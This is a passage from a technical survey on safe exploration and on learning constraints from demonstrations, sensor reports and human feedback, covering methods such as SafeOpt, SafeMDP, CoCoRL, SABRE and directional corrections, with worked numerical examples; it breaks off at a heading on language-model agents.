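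More reliable people often cost more. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) weighs reliability against the cost of asking. If errors are independent, an answer from someone who is right 99 per cent of the time shifts the log odds as much, on average, as 5.4 answers from people who are right 80 per cent of the time. By this measure, the more reliable person is worth asking if they cost less than 5.4 times as much. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the question and the person together. In its tests, this worked better than choosing only one of them or choosing at random.

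Results with simulated annotators may not carry over to people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced human preferences to test several methods for choosing questions. None beat random selection, and all predicted the preferences poorly. The paper's own method is designed for a single annotator, so the result doesn't rule out methods that model differences between people, but it does make random selection an important baseline.

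### When the answer is "it depends"

An expert may be unable to answer yes or no because the learner's description of the state leaves out something the rule depends on. Suppose p1 is permitted by day and forbidden at night, but the learner's description doesn't include the time. If 60 per cent of the questions come by day and the expert answers each correctly, 50 questions will produce 30 answers of "permitted" and 20 of "forbidden". A learner that assumes each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong will multiply the odds that p1 is permitted by 9 for each of the 10 extra "permitted" answers. It will then be almost certain that p1 is permitted, and will cross it at night.

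With a 10 per cent error rate, about 5 of the 50 answers should contradict the rest, so 20 contradictions are far too many. The learner should question its description of the state before concluding that the expert is unreliable. If the expert can answer "it depends", one question is enough to expose the problem with the description, whereas a form that allows only "permitted" and "forbidden" hides it.

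The learner should next ask what the answer depends on. Ijju (2023), in *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, lists questions about a feature's usefulness as a separate type of query. If the expert names the time of day, the learner can replace p1 with two entries, one for day and one for night. Each earlier answer then applies only to the time of day when its situation occurred, if the learner recorded that time. The agent should treat the night entry as uncertain until the expert has answered for night-time, however many daytime answers it has.

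Chew and colleagues distinguish unstable judgments, where one person answers the same ambiguous case differently on different occasions, from stable disagreements between people about the right answer. If one supervisor always permits crossing p1 and another always forbids it under the same conditions, adding the time of day won't resolve the disagreement. The learner needs information about whose rule applies, because averaging their answers would produce a rule that neither supervisor holds.

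## Relaxing a cautious constraint without violating the true one

If an expert confirms that the rules permit crossing p1 by day, the agent can do so, but it needs more evidence to relax its constraint anywhere else. An agent that may not break the true constraint even while learning must gather that evidence without leaving the certified safe set. It can measure or ask questions there, and it enlarges the set only when the results certify that the addition is safe. PCSE's cost condition is weaker because it limits only the estimated cost, whereas a certified set must allow for the worst case that fits the evidence.

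### Why the agent needs an assumption

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call this task hopeless without assumptions. The agent would not know where to begin, so someone must supply a starting set that is known to be safe. The agent also needs an assumption that links the cases it has tested to those it hasn't.

In the running example, nothing links r to the ground under the 12-step route, so no number of trips along that route can certify r. Only p1 and p2 are connected, and since both may be forbidden, learning that one is forbidden doesn't certify the other.

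### Using smoothness to certify nearby places

Suppose a robot can measure a safety value wherever it stands, such as the steepest slope it can climb minus the slope at that point. Values of at least 0 are permitted, and the value changes by at most 0.2 per metre. If the value at the starting point is at least 0.6, the value can't drop below 0 within 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 metres, so the robot may go that far.

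At 2.5 metres, the first measurement guarantees a value of only 0.1. If the robot measures there and gets a lower bound of 0.3, it can certify another 1.5 metres and extend the set to 4 metres, whereas a lower bound of 0.1 would not extend the set at all.

In general, let ℓ(x) be the lower bound at a place x in the safe set, L the largest possible change per unit of distance d, and h the threshold. The robot can certify a new place x′ if

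$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h .$$

The rule requires a numerical safety measurement, which the learner in ICRL doesn't receive. It can work for constraints on slope or distance, but not for a constraint about whose permission the robot needs.

Sui and colleagues use the rule in an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the best option while trying only safe ones. One of their applications is choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal injuries, where patterns similar to a safe one are likely to be safe too. In this version, the same measured value determines both how good an option is and whether it is safe. Each round has four steps:

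1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements and calculate a lower and an upper bound for each option, keeping the tightest bounds so far.
2. Certify new options with the rule above.
3. Within the certified set, find the options that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest interval.

An option might enlarge the set if a result equal to its upper bound would certify a new option. Suppose the robot considers places half a metre apart, so the first uncertified one is at 3.5 metres. A place at 1 metre with an upper bound of 0.45 can't enlarge the set, because even that value would certify ground only up to 3.25 metres. A place at 2.5 metres with an upper bound of 0.5 might extend the set to 5 metres.

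SafeOpt can't certify a permitted region on the far side of a wide forbidden strip, because it would have to cross the strip to get evidence. Sui and colleagues therefore compare its result with the best option a safe learner could reach from the starting set, which may be worse than the best option overall.

For SafeOpt, "no violations" means high probability. Every option it tries is safe, over all rounds together, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires a safe starting set, a correct L, bounded noise and a known limit B on the function's complexity. It also requires very wide intervals. They extend √β standard deviations to each side, where

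$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$$

and γ_t is the most information that t measurements can provide about the function. With δ = 0.1 and measurement noise as large as the prior uncertainty, this comes to more than 35 standard deviations after one measurement.

### Making sure the agent can return

SafeOpt can try any certified option next, but a robot has to travel between places, and it may enter a safe place that it can't leave safely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions. The robot must be able to reach the new place from the current safe set and have a safe path back. A crater with a flat floor and steep walls would fail the second condition.

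The SafeMDP algorithm takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state where a measurement could enlarge the set of states classified as safe. It assumes a finite number of states and known, deterministic transitions. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores all safely reachable states, up to a chosen accuracy.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre terrain model of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. In 525 rounds it explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck. A version that checked for a return path but not for steep slopes entered a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A third version, which measured the most uncertain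 safe move without considering whether this would enlarge the safe set, was safe but explored only a small part of the area.

There were no violations in this test, but it covered only one map. The theorem doesn't guarantee that result, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 to avoid excessive caution, which put the confidence bounds about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean. With bounds that narrow, a move that only just passes the check has about an 8 per cent chance, under the model, of exceeding the 25-degree threshold. The extra 5 degrees gave the rover some protection.

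### What later versions guarantee

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) identifies intervals chosen by rule of thumb as a potential cause of violations, and the need to know B as a serious obstacle to real-world use. Its alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), certifies options using only L and a limit on the measurement error. If readings are wrong by at most 0.1, a reading of 0.7 means the true value is at least 0.6, whatever the Gaussian process predicts.

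The Gaussian process then only helps choose what to measure, so adjusting its intervals can't make the agent unsafe, as *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) explains. The agent is certain not to violate the constraint, provided that both limits and the starting set are correct. The paper suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that this isn't trivial in practice. If the value in the worked example could really change by 0.3 per metre, a lower bound of 0.6 would certify only 2 metres, and the robot might violate the constraint in the third.

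Other recent methods give weaker guarantees. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety with high probability for each iteration separately, so the risk of a violation can accumulate over a long run. If each trial has an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 100 trials is 63 per cent.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts the intervals according to how often violations occur, aiming for a target rate. With a target of 5 per cent, one violation changes the interval setting as much as 19 safe trials change it in the other direction. "Safe" here refers to an observed rate of violations, so the method suits only constraints for which occasional violations are acceptable.

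Two papers from 2026 extend safe exploration to agents that can't predict their movements exactly. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) starts from a set of states in which the agent can remain indefinitely. It then uses smoothness to expand two safe sets, a pessimistic one from the lower bounds and an optimistic one from the upper bounds. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), data from the safe zone improve the agent's model of its movement, and a better model enlarges the zone. The paper proves that this process never shrinks the zone and converges to an equilibrium.

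An emergency stop can replace a path back to safety. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines a Gaussian process with a stop action and keeps the agent within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ. It also penalises the agent for stopping, so the agent learns to avoid situations that require a stop. This works only where stopping is safe, which may not be the case in the middle of a motorway, for example.

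### Combining demonstrations known to be safe

CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning) enlarges the certified set without any safety measurements. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume that every demonstrated policy obeys the same unknown limits on expected cost. Unlike the ICRL methods above, CoCoRL doesn't require each demonstrator's reward to be known, and the demonstrations don't have to be optimal.

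Suppose policies π₁ and π₂ are both safe, and an agent picks one of them at random before each trip, choosing π₁ with probability λ. Its expected cost J is then the weighted average of theirs:

$$J(\text{mixture})=\lambda J(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J(\pi_2)\le \xi ,$$

where ξ is the limit. The average of two numbers that don't exceed the limit can't exceed it either. The same is true of any number of policies and constraints, so the set of safe policies is convex.

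CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected totals of certain features and assumes that costs are weighted sums of these features. If one safe driver averages 2 seconds per trip speeding and 6 seconds too close to the car ahead, and another averages 8 and 1, then an even mixture of the two averages 5 and 3.5 and is also safe, as is any other policy with those averages. With only these two demonstrations, the set known to be safe is the line segment between the two points. A third safe demonstration off the line through them expands the set to a triangle, while one on the segment adds nothing. The edges of the resulting shape become the inferred constraints, and the agent can optimise any new reward within them.

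Lindner and colleagues prove that CoCoRL's certified set is as large as it can be without further assumptions, because the true limits might lie exactly along the set's edges. CoCoRL can still seem overcautious. If one demonstration crosses patch x and another crosses patch y, CoCoRL doesn't certify a trip that crosses both, since the unknown rule may allow only one crossing per trip.

If all the demonstrations are safe and the learner knows their expected features exactly, "no violations" means that the expected cost is certain to stay within the limits. Under a soft constraint, individual trips may still exceed them. When the learner estimates the features from recorded trips, the guarantee is that, with high probability, the expected cost will exceed the limits by no more than ε. With ten features, three constraints, 200 demonstrated policies and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires about 47,000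 recorded trips for each policy to give a 95 per cent chance that the expected cost exceeds no limit by more than 0.1.

The certified set must also grow large enough to be useful. If demonstrators are optimal for varied linear rewards drawn from the same distribution as the agent's future tasks, their policies lie at corners of the true safe set, and the learner eventually sees every corner that matters. The theorem's bound is loose, though. For a set with 100 corners, it requires about 15,200 demonstrations to reduce the chance of doing worse than the best safe policy to 5 per cent.

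In 10 × 10 gridworlds with limits on visits to ten cells, CoCoRL returned safe policies in tests with 100 random seeds, including when the goals or the dynamics changed. None of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies, even when given the demonstrators' true rewards. Choosing the best demonstrated policy for each new reward worked as well as CoCoRL when the dynamics stayed the same, but was unsafe when they changed.

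Lindner and colleagues also simulated a car at a four-way intersection. In one test, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then had to drive straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then drove among aggressive ones. It stayed safe in both tests and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy within the certified set, and a default controller kept the car stopped before the intersection, so part of the safety record comes from cars that never crossed. These results are again observed counts, from five random seeds and synthetic demonstrations.

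### Expanding the set with yes-or-no labels

People can usually say whether an action is safe, but not how close it is to being unsafe. In the worked example, a value of 0.3 at 2.5 metres certified another 1.5 metres, whereas "permitted" would certify only that point. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) therefore assumes that the true rule belongs to a known family of candidates. If the family contains only rules that permit everything up to some distance, "permitted" at 2 metres certifies all the ground before it. If 6 metres is forbidden, the ground between 2 and 6 metres remains uncertain.

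Their algorithm, SABRE, works as follows:

1. Keep every rule in the family that agrees with the labels so far.
2. Restrict the agent to policies that are safe under all these rules.
3. Among those policies, train one to reach states where the rules disagree about an action.
4. Run that policy, then ask the expert about the disputed actions in the states it visited.
5. Repeat with the new labels. At the end, choose the certified policy that earns the most reward.

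The agent can ask about an action without taking it. In Bennett and colleagues' example, a cleaning robot could stop at the top of the stairs and ask later whether driving forward would have been safe.

SABRE guarantees no violations during or after training, but only if the family of rules contains the true one, every label is correct and the agent knows a policy that is always safe, such as standing still or handing control to an expert. One wrong label can remove the true rule from the list, and the agent may then certify a forbidden action. If the expert could make mistakes, the agent would need to assign probabilities to the rules, as in the last section, and could no longer be certain of avoiding violations.

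SABRE asks about every disputed action it finds, without looking for the most informative ones, but it still needs few labels compared with episodes. To get ten times closer to the best safe policy, it may need at least ten times as many episodes, while the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. In a small test with five-step episodes, Bennett and colleagues ran it for 7,000 episodes and repeated the run five times. It reached nearly the best possible reward with no unsafe actions and asked about roughly 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. The agent first followed a low-reward path, where it could learn the safety rule quickly, and then turned to the high-reward path.

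Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object to the assumption that a safe action always exists. Even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action when travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall. The agent therefore has to check that it will still have safe actions later in the episode.

The LoBiSaRL method allows for noisy labels and random movements. It models the chance that an action is safe as an increasing function of a weighted sum of known features. These features must change smoothly between similar states and actions. It also needs a conservative policy that limits how far the state can move in one step, such as driving at a low constant speed. The further the agent's actions depart from this policy, the further the state may move, and the larger the safety margin has to be.

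The worked example roughly illustrates the trade-off if we ignore the effect of the action itself. With ten steps left, a robot that moves at most 0.1 metres per step can travel 1 metre, which may reduce its safety value by 0.2. At 0.3 metres per step, it can travel 3 metres, which may reduce it by 0.6. If the lower bound on the current safety value is 0.4, the slow policy is safe to the end, but the fast one may not be.

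LoBiSaRL guarantees with high probability that every remaining action in the episode is safe. The guarantee depends on the assumed features and smoothness, and on the limits to movement. In experiments, Wachi and colleagues found it safer than existing methods without a large loss of reward.

### When the constraint changes

The safe sets in SafeOpt and SABRE never shrink, because their evidence remains valid indefinitely. If the constraint can change, old evidence loses its value over time. Suppose the safety values in the worked example can fall by up to 0.02 per day. Each lower bound then falls by 0.02 per day, and the distance it certifies shrinks by 0.1 metres per day.

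| Days since both measurements | Certified by the lower bound of 0.6 at the start | Certified by the lower bound of 0.3 at 2.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 3 m | 1 to 4 m |
| 10 | up to 2 m | 2 to 3 m |
| 15 | up to 1.5 m | 2.5 m only |
| 20 | up to 1 m | nothing |

After day 10, a gap opens between the two areas. A robot still in the far area then has no certified way back, even though its position may stay certified until day 15. The robot therefore has to return or take new measurements before the gap opens.

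Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, prove that an agent can avoid violations in every round if the constraint changes slowly. Earlier work on this kind of problem mostly guaranteed only that total violations would grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the agent could still break the rule in some rounds. In each round t, the agent chooses an option x_t and only then learns the loss function f_t and the constraint g_t, where g_t(x) ≤ 0 means that x is permitted. No option's constraint value can change by more than δ between rounds (here δ is a rate of change, not a probability). The agent therefore chooses an option that satisfied the previous constraint with a margin of δ:

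$$g_{t-1}(x_t)+\delta\le 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g_t(x_t)\le g_{t-1}(x_t)+\delta\le 0 .$$

For example, if the last speed limit was 50 and it can change by at most 2 per round, driving at 48 is safe whatever the new limit is. "No violations" is guaranteed here, as long as the assumptions are true.

The simplest version of the method solves a full constrained problem in every round. Another version needs less computation. It adds a penalty for approaching the limit and chooses the option with the lowest total of loss and penalty. If the last option had a margin of more than δ, the agent can lower the penalty, but only in small steps. If the margin was smaller, the agent has to raise the penalty by a large enough step to restore the margin before the next round, so no single step size suits both cases.

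The proofs for both versions assume convex sets of options, a known safe first option, convex and smooth constraint functions, and smooth, strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. An extension covers losses that are convex but not strongly convex, with a weaker performance guarantee. In every round, some option must satisfy the constraint by at least a fixed margin G. If δ were larger than G, the agent might find no option with the required margin.

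The agent also pays for its caution. If the losses are strongly convex and V is their total change over T rounds, its average extra loss compared with the best permitted option in each round is at most of order

$$\sqrt{V/T+\delta} .$$

If the constraint keeps changing at the same rate, the guaranteed bound on the extra loss doesn't fall to zero, however long the agent runs. Dividing δ by four halves the part of the bound that comes from the changing constraint.

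Hamoud and colleagues let the agent see the whole constraint after each round, including its values for options it didn't choose, which is much more information than a robot usually has. A robot that learns only about its own position has to allow for distance as well as time, as in the table. The assumption of slow change also excludes many ordinary rules. If someone closes p1 overnight, it goes from permitted to forbidden in one step, and a δ large enough to allow for this would prevent the agent from ever crossing p1. The agent instead needs current evidence from a sensor or a person before each crossing.

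## Revising constraints in operation from sensing and human corrections

A deployed agent can gather current evidence while it works. It plans with the constraint hypotheses it holds, starts to act, and monitors its sensors and any human supervisors. When a sensor reading or human correction contradicts some hypotheses, the agent deletes them, or lowers their probability if the evidence could be wrong, and then replans. Most methods of this kind let the agent enter places it hasn't certified as safe, so they risk violations that SafeOpt and SABRE are designed to rule out.

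Deleting hypotheses works well when the sensor is reliable and the rule stays the same. If the rule can change, the agent should keep its reports with their dates, because a hypothesis it deleted last month may be true today.

### Trading risk against path length

The belief that Chou and colleagues compute from demonstrations gives every proposed path a probability of being safe. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters of the constraint, such as the edges of a box-shaped obstacle, and b(θ) for the belief. For a path ξ, the probability is

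$$\Pr(\xi \text{ safe})=\int_{\Theta_s(\xi)} b(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

where Θ_s(ξ) contains the parameter values under which the path breaks no rule.

To minimize violations, the robot can use this probability to choose the path most likely to be safe. If travel cost matters too, it can choose the path with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of safety. In the earlier task with a 6-step route across p1 and a 10-step detour, p1 is permitted with probability 1/3. The ratio is 6 ÷ (1/3) = 18 for the short route and 10 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If new evidence raised the probability to 2/3, the short route's ratio would fall to 9 and the robot would cross p1.

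The ratio has no term for the harm a violation does. A 61 per cent chance that p1 is permitted is enough for the robot to cross it, whether a mistake would scratch a bumper or injure someone. To account for that harm, a designer has to add a penalty for violations or set a minimum probability of safety.

Computing the integral is difficult when θ has many parameters, so the planner looks for boxes of parameter values that a single path can satisfy and adds up their volumes. The sum never overstates the path's safety under the belief, though the planner may miss a better path. For more complicated movements or constraints, the planner draws a finite sample of constraints, such as 100. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the sample may leave out the relevant constraint.

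### What a sensor report rules out

A sensor reading often doesn't show exactly where the problem is. When a robot arm meets unexpected resistance, for example, the contact may be anywhere beyond the joint that registered it. Chou and colleagues represent such a reading as a set of states of which at least one is unsafe, and they keep only the hypotheses that forbid at least one state in the set. A reading can also show that at least one of several states is safe.

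In the running example, a report that at least one of r and p1 is forbidden rules out only one of the six hypotheses, the one that permits both. A report that at least one of them is permitted rules out two.

Vague reports also take much longer to process. Adding a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because the scan showed whether each point was safe. Adding one contact with 300 possible locations took 30 minutes, because the solver had to allow for every combination of unsafe points. Chirra and colleagues' segment labels avoid this calculation but wrongly forbid some safe states.

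### Preparing contingencies in advance

The robot can work out its responses before it sets off. It makes an initial plan and marks the points on it that some hypotheses forbid. If the robot switches plans only when it finds the current one unsafe, these are the only points where it could need a different plan. For each one, it updates its belief as if a sensor had reported the point unsafe, and plans from there. It repeats this for the doubtful points on each new plan, which produces a tree of contingency plans.

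The tree can be small, because the belief rules out some sequences of reports. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, the initial plan passes two doubtful points, A and B. Every box that fits the demonstration and covers B also covers A, so if A is safe, B must be too, and the robot needs a contingency only for A.

Preparing the tree requires a finite list of possible sensor readings and a limit on the number of successive surprises. It also assumes that the robot won't meet a kind of obstacle missing from its model. If any of these assumptions fails, the robot has to stop and replan, which can be slow.

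### Results, and learning through contact

Chou and colleagues tested the method on three tasks.

| Task | Sensing | Measure | Their method | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor carrying an unknown weight past an obstacle | contact and motor effort | violations per trip | 0.54 | 1.30 when obeying as many sampled constraints as possible; 9.10 when avoiding little beyond what is certainly forbidden |
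| Seven-joint arm beside a storage rack | contact, roughly located | joint movement, in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 without demonstrations or assumed box shapes; 143.31 when assuming untested moves are safe |
| Quadrotor in a maze | laser with a 2-metre range | control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 when using only certified space; 5.51 when assuming unknown space is free |

In the first task, the initial plan had a 69 per cent chance of being safe under the robot's belief about the constraints. The first four contingencies had chances of 55, 56, 74 and 98 per cent under the updated beliefs. These figures imply just over 0.52 violations per trip, close to the observed 0.54. The researchers drew the true constraints from the robot's own belief, so the agreement shows that the planner calculated the risk correctly, but does not show whether such beliefs are right about real obstacles.

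In the second task, the arm's initial model wrongly included only one box-shaped obstacle, and the arm hit a second. The method detected the error only because no single box could explain both the contact and the demonstrations. It then switched to a model with two boxes and replanned, and the arm reached its goal.

In the first two tasks, the robot learned where the limits were by exceeding them. A bump sensor detects an obstacle only on contact, which is acceptable for a slow, padded arm touching a shelf. But a real quadrotor could crash at the first touch, and near people, contact may be the harm the constraint is meant to prevent. In the maze, Chou and colleagues therefore required the quadrotor to see each doubtful point from earlier on its path, with enough room to brake before reaching it. It still used only about a fifth as much effort as a planner that stayed in certified space.

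### Corrections that give a direction

People can object before contact, and to things that a bump sensor can't detect. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, let a person correct a moving robot by pushing it or pressing a key. The robot uses only the direction of the correction, so the person doesn't have to judge how far it should move. It repeatedly plans a short distance ahead and carries out the first action, a technique called model predictive control (MPC). A plan ξ is permitted if

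$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0 ,$$

where the φ are known features of the plan and the r weights θ are unknown. The robot chooses the plan that minimises

$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\gamma\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big) .$$

J is the cost of the task. The second term becomes very large near the constraint's boundary, and γ sets how early it starts to matter.

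The method assumes that a correction in direction a would, on average, reduce B under the true weights. It also assumes that the person acts before the plan breaks the rule. Each correction therefore leaves only the weights for which

$$\langle a,\nabla B(\xi,\theta)\rangle\le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_\theta(\xi)<0 .$$

For example, a robot might not know how far to stay from a vase. It considers clearances from 0 to 2 metres and assumes 1 metre for now, but plans to pass at 1.2 metres because of the penalty near the boundary. If the person pushes it away from the vase, the first inequality implies that the required clearance is more than 1 metre, and the second implies that it is less than 1.2 metres. A push towards the vase would imply that the required clearance is less than 1 metre.

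The second inequality can be dangerous if the person reacts late. Suppose the person wants a clearance of 1.5 metres but pushes only when the robot is already too close. The robot still infers that the desired clearance is between 1 and 1.2 metres, which rules out the true value.

### How many corrections the robot needs

After each correction, the robot fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside the remaining set of weights and uses its centre as the next estimate. Every new cut passes through the current estimate, so a central estimate ensures that the cut removes a substantial part of the set. Xie and colleagues derive their bound from the claim that at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume remains after each correction. The number of corrections is then at most

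$$K=\left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(\tau_r\rho^{\,r}/V_0\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil .$$

V₀ is the volume of the initial set, ρ is the radius of a ball of weights that the person would accept, and τ_r is the volume of a unit ball in r dimensions. For a simulated pendulum with two weights, the formula gives 16 corrections. (The paper prints 17.28 because its calculation omits τ_r, which is π here.) For a two-link arm with five weights, the formula gives 69. In simulation, the robot needed about 12 corrections on average for the pendulum and 25 to 30 for the arm.

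The claimed fraction is slightly too small when there are two weights. If the remaining set is a triangle, a cut through the centre parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of its area, which is more than half. The guaranteed limit for the pendulum should therefore be somewhat higher than 16.

Fifteen people tested the method in two computer games, one with a drone that had to fly through a gate and one with a robot arm that had to reach through a slot. Each person made ten attempts at each game, with at most 25 corrections per attempt. They succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts at both games, using an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving, with the pot's nozzle sealed during training. They succeeded in 84 per cent of attempts, with an average of 6.9 corrections. The correction averages exclude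 failed attempts.

Most failures came from wrong corrections. In one drone attempt, the person pressed "up" by mistake at the start and couldn't undo the mistake, because the method never restores deleted weights. Xie and colleagues suggest relaxing the inequalities slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections. If the robot lowered the probability of the contradicted weights instead of deleting them, later corrections could outweigh the mistake.

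If the initial set didn't contain the true weights, the estimates drift towards the set's outer edge, so the method can detect the error. It may miss a mistaken correction, because the estimates would gather along the cut made by that correction, which can be far from the outer edge.

### Stop signals

Someone who can't tell which way the robot should move can still stop it. Xie and colleagues include an emergency stop, after which the person restarts the robot from a safe place. Their algorithm doesn't update the constraint after a stop, although the stop is evidence that some part of the robot's recent or planned movement was unacceptable.

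Chou and colleagues' rule for vague reports could apply to this evidence. If the robot travels at 0.5 metres per second and the person takes 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to react to something it has already done, the cause lies 25 to 75 centimetres back along the path. If r and p1 are both in that stretch, the stop rules out only one of the six hypotheses. If the stretch contains p1 and otherwise only permitted ground, p1 must be forbidden, which rules out two. A cautious person may stop the robot before it reaches the problem, so the set of possible causes should also include the ground just ahead.

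A probabilistic method can allow for uncertain timing only if it models when people react. Xie and colleagues adapted an earlier approach in which the chance of a stop rises exponentially with the constraint value g. In the pendulum test, this approach learned the wrong weights when the simulated person could react further from the boundary, while the method based on directions remained accurate. The comparison treated the same simulated corrections as stop signals, so it doesn't show how well the approach works with real stops.

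### Spoken warnings

People can use words to warn a robot about a whole area before it gets there. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets people give a robot instructions such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which relates words to images, finds the described object in the robot's camera view and draws a box around it. The robot uses its depth camera to project the box onto the floor, then adds the projected area to its forbidden area.

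A moving robot also has to avoid positions from which it can no longer stop or turn in time. Santos and colleagues calculate these positions with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which finds every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force the robot into the forbidden area, whatever control it applies. A safety controller takes over when the robot is about to enter such a state, and the normal planner controls the robot the rest of the time. After a warning, the calculation starts from the previous result, which is faster than starting from scratch.

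The robot with this safety controller obeyed the warning in two simulated homes and in a real-world test with caution tape. A version that gave the warning to the planner but had no safety controller broke a constraint in all three tests. In the caution-tape test, the robot with the controller took 26.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 17.6 seconds for a robot that drove through the taped area.

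Timing and wording both affected the results. In one simulated home, updating the safety controller took 3 seconds, long enough for the robot to travel 3 metres at top speed. A warning given 12 seconds into the trip came too late for the robot to avoid the area completely, so the controller could only get it out as quickly as possible. The robot marked an area 0.83 times the size of the true one when told to avoid the "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times the size when told to avoid the "exercise station", so at least three quarters of the larger area was permitted.

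### What silence is worth

If nobody objects while the robot crosses p1, this is evidence that p1 is permitted only if someone was watching and would have objected to a violation. Let w be the probability that a supervisor would have noticed and objected if p1 were forbidden. If supervisors never object to permitted crossings, the probability of no objection is 1 when p1 is permitted and 1 − w when it is forbidden, so one crossing without an objection multiplies the odds that p1 is permitted by 1/(1 − w).

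The table starts from the usual probability of 1/3 and compares two cases, each with ten crossings. In the first, each crossing has an independent chance of an objection. In the second, the supervisor is either attentive for all ten crossings or absent for all ten.

| Chance of an objection to a violation (w) | After one silent crossing | After ten, with separate chances | After ten, with the same attention throughout |
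|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | above 0.999 | 0.83 |

While its supervisor is on holiday, a robot that counts each trip without a correction as separate evidence can become almost certain that p1 is permitted. Even a supervisor who is present may not correct a violation, because they may be looking at something else, may not know the rule, or may think the violation isn't worth an interruption.

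A working bump sensor meets the condition much better, because it is always on and reacts to every contact strong enough to register. Chou and colleagues can therefore record as free any space the arm has passed through without setting off the sensor. The lack of a signal is no evidence that the robot has followed a rule about privacy or keeping a carpet clean, since breaking such a rule would not set off the sensor.

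Xie and colleagues assume that the person considers all movement before an emergency stop safe. This is reasonable when someone is watching one robot closely with a finger on the stop key, as in their study, but not when one supervisor is responsible for twenty robots. The absence of a stop also provides no evidence about places the robot didn't go. In the drone game, every target was above the gate, so nearly all the corrections concerned its top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but not the bottom one, and a drone sent to a target below the gate would fail.

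Waiting until after a crossing to see whether anyone objects is also too late to prevent a violation. The robot can instead show its intended path first and give people time to object, as the drone game did by drawing the current plan on the screen. A visible acknowledgement would be better still, because it would show that the person had looked.

### Tightening quickly and relaxing slowly

Suppose crossing a patch saves 4 steps and a violation is as bad as 100 extra steps. The robot should then avoid the patch whenever the probability that it is forbidden exceeds 4 per cent. If that probability is 1 per cent, one warning from a person who is wrong one time in ten raises it to about 8 per cent, so the robot should avoid the patch. If the probability starts at 50 per cent, the robot needs two "permitted" answers, with the same error rate and independent errors, before it should cross. Warnings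 and "permitted" answers are equally reliable, but the robot needs more evidence to cross because a violation is much worse than a detour.

The evidence for relaxing a constraint is also usually weaker, because it often consists only of silence, whereas a warning is a deliberate act. With w = 0.2 and an independent chance of a warning on each crossing, it would take 15 crossings without a warning to bring the probability that the patch is forbidden down from 50 to below 4 per cent, and the robot shouldn't be making those crossings anyway.

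Mistaken warnings last because a robot that wrongly treats a patch as forbidden stays away and gets no evidence that would correct the mistake. If it wrongly treats the patch as permitted, it keeps crossing it, and someone may eventually object. Santos and colleagues' robot cannot relax its constraints, because each update can only add to the forbidden area. It would continue to drive around a coffee spill after someone had wiped it up.

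Detours caused by mistaken warnings can add many steps. Suppose a robot makes 500 trips and receives one mistaken warning every 50 trips, and each warning adds 4 steps to every later trip until the robot removes it. If the robot never removes a warning, it walks 9,000 unnecessary steps. If it asks about each warning 50 trips after receiving it and gets a correct answer, it walks 1,800 unnecessary steps, so nine questions save 7,200 steps.

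The robot should therefore recheck each warning on a set date, and the patch should stay closed until the check is complete. For the coffee spill, the robot can look at the floor again from permitted ground. If the warning was about an expensive rug, the camera will still show the rug, so the robot has to ask its owner.

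## Constraint revision by language-model agents

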